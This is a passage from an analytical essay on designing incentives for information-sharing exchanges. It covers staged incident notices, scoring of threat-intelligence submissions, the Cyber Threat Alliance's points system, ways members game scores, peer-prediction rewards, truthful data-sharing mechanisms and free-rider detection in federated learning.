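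Who controls the deadline also differs. Project Zero can publish after 90 days even if the maker isn't ready, and it gains nothing by leaving the maker's customers exposed. A member that finds an attack on its own product decides when the fix is finished, and it may benefit if its rivals remain vulnerable in the meantime.

An exchange would have to set the limit on delays itself to get the advantages of coordinated disclosure. A member that wanted to delay a report would state the purpose and an end date, and could extend the delay only if the exchange or a neutral party agreed. The exchange could also separate sharing from publication, as in the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members share research with each other before publishing it.

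### Warning first, details later

A member can report both quickly and carefully by sending a short notice first and the details later. In the notice, the member would name the kind of danger and the products it might affect, state how sure it is, suggest what recipients can do in the meantime, and give a date for the full report.

The nuclear industry has long worked this way. IAEA guidance describes a preliminary report, then a main report once the investigation is complete, and a follow-up if new facts emerge. The preliminary report covers what happened, what the plant did immediately and how serious the event seems. The root cause can wait for the main report, which makes sense because root-cause findings take the longest to establish and lose their value slowly.

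Deadlines can also vary with severity. Swiss rules require a nuclear plant to telephone the regulator immediately after a serious incident and to send an event report within 36 hours. For an ordinary reportable event, the plant has 24 hours to telephone and 30 days to send the report.

The benefit of an early notice depends on what recipients can do with it. The bare summary in the earlier example was worth 15 of the attack's 100 units. If the developer sends that summary on the day of confirmation and the rest 14 days later, after its fix, the total value is 15 + 85 × 0.38, or about 47 units, compared with 38 if it sends everything after the fix. If the notice also included a temporary filter that raised its value to 50 units, the total would be about 69. But the filter might reveal how the attack works, so the developer would have to weigh the added value against the risk of a leak.

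A notice can be useful even when it contains very little. In July 2025, Project Zero began making a public announcement within about a week of telling a maker about a flaw. The announcement names the affected product and says when the 90-day disclosure deadline ends, but gives no technical details. It helps companies that build on the product prepare for a fix, and gives attackers little they can use.

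Early notices also make it harder to manipulate the date of confirmation. Once a member has sent one, the exchange has its own record that the member knew about the danger by that day.

The main weakness of staged reporting is that the later stages may never arrive. NEA calls the lack of follow-up information one of the main weaknesses of the international nuclear systems, and says that countries mostly don't report what further corrective action they took. In a safety exchange, a member could send an alarming notice, get credit for being prompt, and never send the promised details, which would make the notice in effect a sanitized report.

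The exchange should therefore count a notice as incomplete until the full report arrives, and tell the other members when a report is overdue. It should also let members withdraw a mistaken notice without penalty, since a member that expects blame for a false alarm will wait until it is sure of the problem before sending a notice.

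## Scoring the reports that members submit

Arrival times show whether members report promptly, but not whether their reports are useful. Reading every submission closely takes a lot of work, so researchers and a few exchanges have tried to score quality instead. The methods differ mainly in how much information the exchange needs. The simplest compares each item with a set of known examples, and the most demanding estimates what the shared pool would be worth without a particular member.

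### Checking items against known examples

Al-Ibrahim and colleagues proposed judging members by a "quality of indicators" score instead of by volume. In their example, a member submits a malware file with a label naming its family. An assessor, which could be the exchange or another member, holds a reference set of files whose families analysts have confirmed by hand. Software works out the typical features of each family, such as file size and the changes the malware makes to an infected computer, and assigns each new file to the family it most resembles.

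The score has four parts:

- Correctness is the share of a member's files whose label matches the family the software predicts.
- Relevance depends on how much other members care about each family. In the test, malware aimed at particular organisations had a weight of 5, trojans 3, and programs that flood websites with traffic 1. Wrongly labelled files got nothing.
- Utility depends on how informative the label is. A recognised family name had a weight of 5, a generic word such as "worm" 2, and an empty one such as "suspicious" 1.
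- Uniqueness is the share of the member's files that nobody else submitted.

The exchange then chooses how much each part counts:

*quality score = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × relevance + w₃ × utility + w₄ × uniqueness*

Al-Ibrahim and colleagues call relevance an average, but their formula divides by the sum of the family weights instead of the number of files. Under the formula as written, a member could double its relevance by sending twice as many files of the same kind, which they wanted to prevent. They report normalised results, so this problem may not affect their test.

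In a hypothetical example, two banks send 10 files each. North Bank labels 8 correctly, 2 from targeted attacks and 6 from website-flooding programs. South Bank labels 5 correctly, all from targeted attacks. Both banks give their remaining files wrong, generic labels. The table uses true averages and divides relevance and utility by 5, so every part runs from 0 to 1.

| | North Bank | South Bank |
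|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Relevance | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Utility | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Uniqueness | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Score with 40% each on correctness and utility, 10% each on the rest | 0.73 | 0.62 |

South Bank scores higher with equal weights and North Bank scores higher with the other set, so whoever chooses the weights decides which bank looks like the weaker contributor. The right weights also vary between recipients. In a 2015 discussion on a mailing list of OASIS, a standards body, one participant passed on a complaint from professional attack investigators that the importance score a producer gives its own report rarely fits other organisations.

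### What the antivirus test found

Al-Ibrahim and colleagues tried the score on 12,187 malware samples from 11 families. The labels came from antivirus vendors whose products scan files on VirusTotal, and the data ran from mid-2011 to mid-2013. Three vendors, numbers 11, 18 and 20, had very high volume but quality scores close to zero. Some others, including numbers 14, 57 and 58, did much better on quality than on volume.

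The test shows that a vendor can rate differently on volume and quality, but it is weak evidence about free-riding because the vendors were labelling files on a scanning service, not deciding what to tell their rivals in an exchange. Al-Ibrahim and colleagues call the three low scorers potential free-riding candidates, but the data don't show what those vendors intended.

A vendor's product can work well even if its labels score low. For example, one vendor labeled a sample "Trojan.Win32.ServStart" where the reference set had "Avzhan". A product that blocks the file under either name protects its customers equally well. The family name matters more to a recipient who wants to know what else the attacker is likely to do.

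The score also penalizes a member who correctly names a new family, because the software can only choose among families it already has and will count the new label as wrong. This is a serious defect for a safety exchange, because members most need to hear about new kinds of danger.

Al-Ibrahim and colleagues left uniqueness out of the test because they considered it trivial to assess, although it is the only one of the four parts that could expose a member who copies. They also call timing very important but don't score it, so a year-old sample scores the same as one from this morning. *Improving quality of indicators of compromise using STIX graphs* describes a newer scoring method that includes both timeliness and completeness.

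*QoI*, a later and shorter paper from an overlapping team (Park, Alasmary and colleagues), uses the same samples and the same hand-picked weights for families and labels. It names vendors 39 and 46 as possible free-riders and doesn't mention the original three. The two papers may not contradict each other, since the vendors are anonymous and their numbers may have changed. But an exchange that planned to discipline members based on such a score would want to know why the suspects differed.

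A good reference set is also hard to build. Al-Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier work on Zeus, a family of malware that steals banking credentials. It took 6 vendors together to detect nearly all the samples and 18 to label nearly all of them correctly. An assessor who relied on a single member's records would therefore mark down some members for correct information missing from those records.

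### Comparing members with each other

An exchange can avoid some of these problems by comparing what its members send. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 lists of internet addresses and 8 lists of malicious files, collected hourly from December 2017 to July 2018. Most were public or commercial feeds, but a few came from individual contributors to ThreatExchange, a closed exchange that Facebook ran for hundreds of organisations.

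One measure, exclusive contribution, is the share of a list's items that appear on no other list of the same kind. It was high nearly everywhere. In four of the six categories of address lists, more than 97% of addresses were on only one list. The figure was 88% for machines that guess passwords and 73% for machines that scan the internet for weaknesses.

High uniqueness is easy to mistake for quality. These four lists show how little the two have to do with each other:

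| List | Items | On no other list of its kind | Accuracy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial list of spam sources | 543,583 | 99.9% | 79% of new addresses were unreachable |
| ThreatExchange contributor's malware files | 944,257 | over 99.99% | VirusTotal scanners flagged 12% of a sample |
| ThreatExchange contributor's scanning machines | 6,066 | 71.3% | No obvious errors |
| Dangerrulez, a list of password-guessing machines | 10,142 | 4.9% | No obvious errors |

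The two most distinctive lists also look the least reliable, though there may be a good explanation for each. Some spam lists deliberately include unreachable addresses that criminals own and might use later. The malware files may include threats aimed at Facebook, such as malicious browser extensions, which ordinary antivirus products tend to miss. As with the two commercial feeds that rarely overlapped, rarity alone doesn't show whether an entry is a discovery or a mistake.

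Low uniqueness is more informative because it is unusual. About 93% of the Dangerrulez addresses were also on Badips SSH, a much larger list that had published 88% of the shared addresses first. Copying would produce this pattern, but Li and colleagues point out that lists can also overlap because they independently detect the same attackers, and the larger list had more chances to detect them early.

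The accuracy check looked for obvious errors, such as addresses that nobody could have reached or those of popular websites, so it gives only an upper limit on accuracy. Even so, 33 of the 47 address lists contained at least one unreachable address, and 21 contained addresses of popular websites. One listed GitHub, where programmers keep their code, and another listed Dropbox. An exchange could run the same check on every submission with almost no effort.

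Li and colleagues measured latency as the time between an item's first appearance anywhere and its appearance on each list. A list's size made little difference to its latency. One ThreatExchange contributor added only about 24 scanning addresses a day but was no slower than several lists that added more than ten times as many. Latency can be measured only for items that at least two members report, so it leaves out a member's exclusive findings, which may be its best. It also measures delay relative to other members, not the lead time that recipients gained.

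Coverage, the share of all relevant dangers that a list includes, is the hardest to measure because it requires knowing every danger that existed. To estimate it for scanning, Li and colleagues used a block of over 16 million mostly unused internet addresses that researchers monitor, where almost any machine scanning at random will show up. The block recorded 20.7 million scanning machines in three months. All the scanning lists combined included less than 2% of them, and only about 10% of the machines that had probed more than 10,000 of the monitored addresses in a day.

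This also explains why uniqueness was so high, since few lists overlap when each covers a tiny part of the whole. In an exchange where members investigate the same few products, honest members' reports would overlap much more, so the same uniqueness score would mean something different.

Duplicates can inflate a count even within one list. Nothink SSH reposted all its previous data at the end of every month, and over 64% of its addresses appeared seven times. An exchange that did not remove duplicates would have credited the list for every appearance.

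Measures of this kind seem to capture lasting traits. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with data from 2016 and found that the prompt lists had been prompt then too, and that mostly the same pairs of lists overlapped. Volume was far less stable. One scanning list added addresses at about 14 times its earlier rate, while another had shrunk by 97%.

None of this measures what a report did for the people who received it. *A different cup of TI*, a study of commercial threat intelligence, reports interviews with 14 security professionals who use such feeds. They cared more about saving their analysts' time than about coverage or volume, and judged feeds mostly by rules of thumb. A score that ignores the time readers spend could rank a member highly even if its reports waste that time.

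### What the pool would lose without a member

A more direct approach is to measure a member's marginal contribution, which is how much less the shared pool would be worth without that member's reports.

Suppose member A sends 1,000 items that everybody already knows. Member B sends 5 new ones, worth 10 units each to the others, and member C copies B's 5 items and submits them an hour later. B contributed all 50 units of the pool's value.

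| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count items | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Remove one member at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all joining orders (Shapley value) | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Credit whoever reported first | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Counting reports puts A far ahead. Removing one member at a time gives A no credit, which is correct, but it also gives B none, because C's copies of B's reports stay in the pool when B leaves. Exclusive contribution and the uniqueness part of the quality score fail in the same way. A member could therefore erase a rival's credit by copying everything the rival sends.

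The Shapley value avoids giving everyone zero. It is the average amount a member adds on joining the pool, taken over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time. B adds 50 units in the half of the orders where it joins before C, and nothing in the other half. The same holds for C with the roles reversed, so each receives 25. The shares always add up to the value of the pool, which is an advantage when an exchange wants to divide fees or rewards.

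But C did nothing to earn half the credit. If a second copier joined, B's share would fall to about 17 units and the two copiers would share about 33. The error comes from assuming that C could have supplied the items without B. If the exchange knew that C had copied, it would treat C's reports as worthless without B's, and the Shapley value would give B all 50 units. If the exchange doesn't know who copied, it can credit the first member to report, but this is a crude substitute.

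Crediting only the first report can be unfair when nobody copied. If C had found the same 5 items independently and reported them an hour after B, an equal split would be more reasonable than giving B everything, especially since a second independent finding makes recipients more confident in the first. The rule also pushes members to submit before they have checked their findings. An exchange could soften it by giving some credit to members who report later but can show, for example with dated test records, that they had the finding before the first report.

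The methods also differ when reports build on each other, as in the earlier scenario where one company posts a malware sample and another analyses it. Suppose the sample alone is worth 10 units, the analysis is worth nothing without the sample, and together they are worth 100. Removing one company at a time credits the sender with 100 and the analyst with 90, a total of 190 for a pool worth 100. The Shapley value gives them 55 and 45. Crediting each company for what it added at the time gives the sender 10 and the analyst 90, which might discourage companies from posting problems they can't solve themselves.

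Calculating Shapley values exactly is impractical in a large exchange, since 50 members can form about 1.1 quadrillion groups. Averaging over a few thousand random joining orders usually gives a good approximation. Estimating what any group's reports would be worth is harder, because that depends on how much harm the reports prevented at each recipient. Li and colleagues note that measuring such effects would require deep access to companies' security operations. An exchange could use rougher evidence, such as how many recipients say that a report was new to them and that they acted on it.

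### How the Cyber Threat Alliance scores its members

The Cyber Threat Alliance does more than most exchanges to make members earn their access. Almost everything public about how it works comes from its own staff or member companies, who want others to join, so this account deserves some caution.

Four competing security companies, Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec, started the Cyber Threat Alliance informally in 2014. Palo Alto Networks' *CryptoWall 3, the Cyber Threat Alliance and the Future of Information Sharing* reports that each member had to share 1,000 unique malware samples a day, and gives an estimate that attackers created about 1 million a day. The founders' combined minimum was therefore at most about 0.4% of the daily total. The rule was easy to check, but it counted samples regardless of whether they mattered.

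Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance* (2017) recounts that after a 90-day trial in 2015, the alliance's founders listed measuring contributions "with more granularity" among four gaps they needed to close. By February 2017, when the alliance became a formal organisation, companies had to contribute daily to remain members.

By that October, the alliance had replaced samples with points. Daniel, its president, told Computerworld Australia that members had to earn at least 10,000 points a day (*Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share*, 2017). An indicator new to the alliance was worth 5 points, and each piece of context, such as the attackers' identity or the industry they were targeting, was worth 10. He expected the formula to become more sophisticated as the alliance learned what members valued.

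This scoring gave members a strong reason to add context to the indicators they sent. A member needed 2,000 new indicators a day to reach the minimum if it sent them without context, but only 286 if it included three pieces of context with each. Rewarding context is a sensible response to the complaints that Automated Indicator Sharing lacked it.

By the same arithmetic, a report of one serious new attack with 20 pieces of context would earn 205 points, about 2% of a day's minimum. A member could therefore meet the requirement every day with routine indicators and lose almost no points by keeping its most important finding to itself.

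Later accounts describe the rules without giving point values. The alliance's chief analytic officer, Neil Jenkins, writes in CyberScoop's *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here's how we're doing it* that the formula rewards timeliness as well as context. Daniel describes a weekly data requirement instead of a daily one in SC Media's *Cyber Threat Alliance CEO and former White House cyber czar*, an interview from when the alliance had 26 members. A weekly minimum is easier to meet for small companies whose findings come in bursts. Members may also have some say in the formula, because the membership terms quoted in a forum post, *How threat intelligence is shared between vendors*, open the alliance's Algorithm and Intelligence committee to all of them. This should help the points reflect what recipients need, though it also lets members argue for rules that suit the data they already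 have.

The alliance attaches the sender's name to each contribution, so members are accountable for what they share. In Automated Indicator Sharing, by contrast, CISA tells recipients to judge the information without regard to the submitter's reputation (*AIS Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment*). That is fairer to an unknown company with a good finding, but it gives members no reputation to protect.

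Naming the sender of a report probably works better for security companies than for other organizations. Security companies mostly report attacks on other people, and Jenkins says the alliance discourages them from including details about victims. A bank that reports a break-in exposes its own failure, so attaching its name could make it report less.

Members also send each other research before publishing it, usually 24 to 72 hours ahead. Jenkins counts more than 215 reports and blog posts shared this way after May 2018, and Cyber Threat Alliance (2025) was still advertising the practice last October. It gives recipients a lead time that the alliance can measure, which is rare. But the sender gives up fairly little, only a few days of exclusivity on research it was going to publish anyway. Early sharing therefore shows that members trust each other with an embargo, but not that they share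 findings they would rather never disclose.

There are some signs that the system produces useful information. Palo Alto Networks reported in 2017 that 40–50% of the shared data was new to many members and that most of this was directly usable. It also described how one shared sample let a member protect 29 organisations before attackers reached them. Palo Alto Networks is itself a member, and it doesn't explain how it arrived at these figures.

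Together, members also seem to send more than the minimum. Jenkins gives a total of over 3.5 million indicators a month. The 2017 minimum could require at most 2,000 bare indicators a day from each member, or about 1.6 million a month from 26 members. However, a couple of large members could account for most of the excess, as with Automated Indicator Sharing.

Daniel told SC Media that the alliance could expel a freeloader in theory but had never had to. Perhaps the rules deter free-riding, or the minimum is low enough that any security company can meet it. Companies that don't want to share also have little reason to apply. In SC Media's *Cyber Threat Alliance's Michael Daniel* (2021), he argues that fewer organisations should share technical threat data because most are bad at it. He also says that failed exchanges tended to suffer from low-quality data and uneven effort. On this view,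 a compulsory minimum suits only companies whose business is collecting such data.

The alliance's favourite success story is its response to the WannaCry ransomware in 2017. As WannaCry spread around the world, security teams spent days looking for the malicious emails they assumed had carried it. The alliance's members compared notes and realised that none of them had seen any. WannaCry was spreading through a flaw in Windows. Daniel estimates that comparing notes cut 24 to 72 hours from the response. But a report that a member hasn't seen any emails is not an indicator, so it would probably have earned no points under the 2017 formula as he described it.

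AMTSO, an association for testing anti-malware products, uses a milder version of the same idea. It encourages members to send at least 200 new malicious samples a day in return for full access to its exchange, according to AMTSO's *RTTL whitepaper* (2025). The exchange receives about 18,500 samples a week, roughly what 13 members would supply if they met that target. AMTSO also contacts contributors whose samples have little value. Contacting them is a good first response to a low score, because the cause may be a badly configured system.

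### How members could game the scores

Once access depends on a score, members have a reason to raise it in whatever way is easiest for them, and each scoring method has its own weakness.

| Trick | Score it inflates | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting one finding into many reports | Counts and points per item | Score the whole incident once |
| Sending rare junk | Uniqueness, exclusive contribution | Give no credit for uniqueness until someone confirms the item |
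| Padding reports with empty context | Points for context, completeness | Credit only context that recipients used |
| Copying another member | Counts, Shapley value | Credit the first report and later ones with proof of independent work |
| Resubmitting public material | Counts, first-report credit | Compare submissions with public sources |
| Reporting before checking | First-report credit, timeliness | Hold back part of the credit until confirmation |

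Splitting a report can greatly increase a member's score. Suppose a member finds an attack that uses ten new addresses and knows three facts about the attackers. Under the alliance's 2017 values, one report that states the facts once would earn 80 points. Ten separate reports that each repeat the facts would earn 350 without adding any information. It isn't clear from Daniel's description how the alliance would have counted them. Scoring by incident removes the incentive to split, but then someone has to decide which reports belong together, and members will argue that their attacks were separate.

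A member could exploit the way the quality score adds its parts together by submitting harmless files that nobody else has and giving each the name of a well-known malware family. Correctness and relevance would be close to zero, but utility and uniqueness would both be 1, so with equal weights the member would score about 0.5. North Bank, which labelled 8 of its 10 files correctly, scored only 0.58. In the antivirus data, vendors 51, 53 and 59 showed a similar pattern, with high utility but insignificant correctness and relevance, even though nobody was trying to game the score.

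Multiplying the other parts of the score by correctness would reduce a junk report's score to nearly zero. But it would also give almost no credit for reporting a new malware family, which the software can't recognise. The exchange could instead leave unfamiliar items unscored for a few months and award the credit later if other members encounter the same thing.

Padding, such as giving the targeted industry as "various", is harder to stop because the exchange wants members to provide context. Asking recipients which details they used would help, but busy recipients may not answer, and friendly members could vouch for each other. Capping the points for context on any one item limits how much members can gain by padding, without requiring anyone's opinion.

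The best defence against recycled material is the automatic comparison with outside sources described earlier. AMTSO says that about 30% of the new threats in its exchange appear there before anywhere else. An exchange using this comparison would still need to allow for members who send known items for a good reason, such as to report that an old attack has returned.

Random checks deter most of these tricks. Suppose that each item earns 5 points, that junk takes no effort to produce, and that the exchange examines 2% of items. Submitting junk loses points on average if the penalty for each junk item found exceeds 250 points, because 2% of 250 is 5. With a penalty of 500, a junk item loses 5 points on average. An honest member with a 1% error rate would lose an average of only a tenth of a point per item to penalties. The checks do require an examiner who can recognise junk, which is fairly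 easy for a wrong internet address and much harder for a claim about a danger that nobody else has seen.

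## Judging reports when nobody knows the right answer

An exchange can't score a report against reference data when only one member has seen the danger. It can instead ask other members what they think of the report, or compare what several members have observed. Either method can fail if members are careless, polite or competing with each other, so researchers have designed scoring rules meant to make honesty the most rewarding choice.

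### Asking the recipients

The simplest approach is to ask each recipient whether a report was new to them and what they changed as a result. The answers come fairly close to measuring the report's value. The second question is also harder to answer favorably just to be polite, because the exchange can ask for details, such as when the recipient installed a filter.

Both questions miss something. A recipient that tests its systems and finds them safe has learned something useful but changed nothing, while one that blocks an innocent address has acted on a bad report. *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence* raises the more basic difficulty that a recipient who already knew the information wouldn't have needed it. The members who most need a report are therefore often the least able to judge it. The paper suggests relying partly on whether a sender's past information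 was useful and timely. That seems reasonable for routine indicators, but it lets an established member send worse reports and still be trusted for its earlier ones.

Rating also takes time and mostly benefits others, so members can free-ride on it too. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, note that people nevertheless left feedback on more than half of the eBay transactions in one large sample. Rewarding people for rating can backfire. Slashdot, a news site, gave users points for moderating comments, and its staff noticed some ratings arriving faster than anyone could have read the comments. On Airbnb, incentives produced reviews that were more negative but probably less closely related to quality, according to *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*

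### Friends and rivals

Members that rate each other may trade favours or retaliate. Before 2014, Airbnb published each review as soon as a guest or host submitted it, so whoever reviewed second could respond to the first review. Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews* describes an experiment in which Airbnb hid reviews until both sides had submitted theirs or until two weeks after checkout. This reduced reciprocity and increased the number of reviews, but even with large samples the researchers could not detect an effect on market outcomes. *Engineering Trust*, however, reports that in laboratory experiments based on patterns from eBay and other platforms, changing how feedback flowed made reputations more accurate and trade more efficient.

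An exchange could easily copy Airbnb's rule, but it would probably help less than it does on Airbnb. Guests and hosts seldom meet again, while members of an exchange may rate each other every quarter and can retaliate for a low mark in the next round. Publishing only average ratings would protect raters better, if enough members rate each report to hide who gave the low mark.

Rivalry may be a bigger problem. *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* (2019) analysed ratings of people who were seeking promotion. Non-peer raters gave higher marks to candidates who met the promotion requirements than to those who didn't. Peers gave higher marks to those who didn't, perhaps to disguise their harshness towards strong candidates. Members of an exchange who behaved like this would mark down the best reports and praise token ones, which is worse than having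 no ratings.

Asking members to rank reports instead of rating them makes such manipulation harder. *Catch Me if I Can* (2020) points out that a dishonest rater can always give good work low scores and bad work high scores. With rankings, the best way to cheat depends on how the rater's own work compares with the work it is ranking, and the rater may not know this.

### Paying for a good prediction

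An exchange that wants careful ratings might reward members for agreeing with each other. But a member that notices something unusual would then do better not to report it. Miller and colleagues show why with an example about product reviews, which applies equally to AI developers testing a reported attack.

Suppose half of all reported attacks are serious and half are minor. A minor attack looks minor to 85% of developers that test it. A serious one also looks minor to 45%, because their tests miss the danger. If one developer's test indicates that an attack is serious, there is a 79% chance that it is, but also a 54% chance that the next developer will call it minor. A developer paid for agreeing with the next one should therefore report "minor", despite its own test result.

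Peer prediction removes this incentive by rewarding a developer for how well its rating predicts another developer's. The exchange uses the first developer's rating to forecast the second's, then scores the first developer on the forecast's accuracy. One suitable score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the second developer's actual rating. This score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

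| What the developer says after its test indicates "serious" | Forecast that the next developer says "minor" | Average pay for agreement | Average prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Serious" (honest) | 54% | 0.46 | −0.69 |
| "Minor" (dishonest) | 71% | 0.54 | −0.75 |

Lying now loses the developer points because it makes the exchange's forecast too confident. The developer doesn't need to do this arithmetic, but it must trust the exchange to do it correctly. Miller and colleagues prove that honest rating is an equilibrium, meaning that a member does best by rating honestly if the others do.

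There is also an equilibrium in which every developer always says "minor". Each forecast then gives that answer a 71% chance and each developer scores −0.34, compared with an average of about −0.63 when all are honest, so developers would score better by agreeing not to test anything.

The reward for honesty is also small, less than a tenth of a point in the example. If a developer gains 12 units by playing down a rival's finding, each point has to be worth well over 100 units to outweigh that gain. Miller and colleagues suggest scaling up the scores to overcome conflicts of interest, but this also increases how much members gain or lose by luck. Averaging a member's score over several other raters removes some of this luck.

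### Subtracting the agreement that takes no effort

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a way to make lazy agreement worthless. Their rule doesn't require the exchange to know how common serious findings are or how accurate its members are. It needs each member to rate several reports:

*reward = agreement on the same report − agreement on different reports*

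Suppose members X and Y both rate report 1. X also rates report 2, which Y hasn't seen, and Y rates report 3, which X hasn't seen. X earns 1 point if the two agree about report 1, and loses 1 point if its rating of report 2 matches Y's rating of report 3. If both always say "serious", X earns 1 point and loses 1, for a total of 0.

Now suppose that 20% of reports are serious and that a member that tests them carefully is right 80% of the time. That member calls 32% of reports serious and is right about half of those. Two careful members agree on the same report when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Their answers on different reports match with probability 0.32² + 0.68², or about 0.565. The average reward for a careful, honest member is the difference, about 0.115.

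| What the member does, if its partner is careful and honest | Agreement on the same report | Agreement on different reports | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests carefully and answers honestly | 0.68 | 0.565 | 0.115 |
| Always says "serious" | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Always says "minor" | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Tests carefully and says the opposite | 0.32 | 0.435 | −0.115 |

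A member rewarded only for agreement would earn 0.68 by always saying "minor", the same as by testing every report. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, always saying "minor" earns nothing, and a member that tests reports raises its reward to about 0.154 by improving its accuracy from 80% to 90%.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest rating is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives members a higher reward. If each report has even a small chance of going to a trusted rater who is honest and more accurate than a coin toss, careful, honest rating is essentially the only equilibrium. An exchange could get this benefit by having its own analysts rate some reports without telling members which ones.

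The proof assumes that a member who makes no effort learns nothing about the report, but members can see some things at a glance, such as its length. Suppose half of all reports are longer than two pages and members call those "serious" without reading them. Their ratings always match on the same report and match half the time on different ones, so they earn 0.5 per rating, more than four times the reward for careful work. Trusted raters would make this less profitable, but only if members are paired with them often enough.

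### Pooling measurements that members might invent

Besides opinions such as ratings, members can share data, for example on how long a common attack goes unnoticed. *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) studies parties that want to know the same average and can each collect measurements at a cost. The measurements follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a known spread.

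Suppose 16 firms want to estimate the average number of hours before anyone notices the attack. This time varies across cases with a standard deviation of 10 hours, and each measurement costs 0.01 units. A firm's total cost is its spending on measurements plus the expected squared error of its estimate. A firm working alone would take 100 measurements, for a total cost of 2 units. If the 16 firms pool their data, total cost is lowest when each takes 25 measurements, at a cost of 0.5 per firm. But a firm that takes no measurements and uses the other firms' 375 has a total cost of only 0.27. Requiring 25 measurements from every firm doesn't help, because a firm can make up its results and leave them out of its own estimate.

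Chen and colleagues' mechanism returns lower-quality data to a firm whose submission differs from the other firms' data. After each firm submits its measurements, the mechanism draws 25 measurements at random from the other firms' data and compares their average with the average of the firm's submission. It returns those 25 unaltered and the rest with random noise added. The larger the gap between the two averages, the more noise it adds. The mechanism also discloses the amount of noise, so that the firm can give the noisy data less weight.

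A firm might take 5 real measurements, fit a curve to them and generate 20 more. The invented measurements add no information about the true average, so the submission is no more accurate than the 5 real ones. The average squared gap between a firm's submission and the comparison sample is 8 for an honest firm and at least 24 for this one. This firm therefore receives noise with at least three times the variance. Withholding 20 of 25 real measurements has the same effect.

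Chen and colleagues prove that collecting 25 measurements and submitting them unaltered is an equilibrium. They also prove that no firm does worse than it would alone and that total costs are at most twice the minimum. In the example, each firm's cost is at most 1 unit. An honest firm still gets some noise, because two honest samples never match exactly.

With four or fewer parties, the mechanism returns everyone's data without checking it. Each party then needs to collect only its share of what one party would have wanted alone. If one collects less, the others' data don't make up the difference. This works for measurements that everyone needs, but it doesn't protect a small group from a member that hides something only its rivals need.

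### Comparing more than the average

*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to data that don't follow a bell curve, including text and images. The Cramér-von Mises test, a standard way to check whether two samples come from the same distribution, compares the share of each sample below a series of cut-offs.

In the simplest version of their mechanism, a member submits a set of numbers. The mechanism picks one value at random from the other members' data as a cut-off and uses the submission to estimate what share of the others' remaining values is below it. The member's penalty is the squared error of that estimate. If the cut-off is 12 hours and 60% of the others' remaining values are lower, an estimate of 58% gives a penalty of 0.0004, while an estimate of 80% gives a penalty of 0.04. The exchange can then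 reward low penalties with payments or access to more of the others' data.

The guarantees depend on how the mechanism makes the estimate. If everyone agrees in advance on how likely each possible distribution is, honest reporting is an exact equilibrium. A more practical version doesn't need this agreement. It adds some of the other members' data to the submission before making the comparison. A member might then gain slightly by lying, but the possible gain shrinks towards zero as the datasets grow. It is at most 0.0005 with 1,000 values on each side of the comparison. In both versions, a member lowers its expected penalty by submitting more genuine data.

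For text and images, the mechanism first uses a neural network to turn each item into several hundred numbers, then averages the penalty over all of them. In one test, a member with 500 real questions from a reading-comprehension dataset added 500 imitations written by a small language model. The member's average penalty rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. Three simpler comparisons also penalised the fakes, but in a simulation with yes-or-no data, each of them rewarded at least one way of inventing data. One of the three was the difference in averages, which Chen and colleagues' mechanism relies on.

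The fakes came from a language model with about a billion parameters, far weaker than the models members could use now. Better imitation alone shouldn't help, because the proofs cover any fabrication based on the member's own data. But the proofs don't cover fabrications from a model that has learned about the same attacks from other sources. Those might contain real information, and the mechanism could reward a member for submitting them.

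### Fake work in federated learning

Organisations already face a similar problem in federated learning, where they train a shared AI model without showing each other their data. In each round, each participant trains the current model on its own data and sends back only the changed parameters. A server averages these and sends out the new model. A participant can skip the training and send something that looks like the result. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) lists several ways to do this, including returning the model unchanged, sending random numbers, and submitting the difference between the last two shared models as new work.

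In *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, Nakamura (2026) studied participants that start honestly and cheat later. An earlier detector relied on a record from each participant of which parameters changed most during training. It added these records up over all rounds, so two honest rounds at the start could hide cheating for a long time. In tests on images of handwritten digits, its F1 score against fakes made from past models was only about 0.2, where 1 means flagging every free-rider and nobody else.

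Nakamura's method judges each round separately. The server has copies of all past models, so it can work out what a fake made from them would look like and check whose submission resembles it. It also compares participants with each other to catch cruder fakes. He tested the method with 10 participants, one of which began cheating in the third round. The average F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 combinations of dataset, data distribution and type of fake, and 0.861 in the other.

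The lower score came mainly from one run of a test in which participants held different kinds of data. In that run, an honest participant's record happened to resemble the simulated fake. The method also assumes that fewer than half of the participants cheat.

A participant can also do real training on almost no data. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) simulated a participant that copied a very small dataset until it was as large as everyone else's. Counting data can't expose this, but a method that examined the participants' updates could, though it sometimes flagged the wrong participant early in training.

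An exchange could borrow Nakamura's idea by having an AI model write token reports from old alerts and checking which members' reports resemble them. But an honest report about a familiar attack would also resemble these token reports, so a match should lead only to a closer reading.

### Whether an exchange meets the conditions

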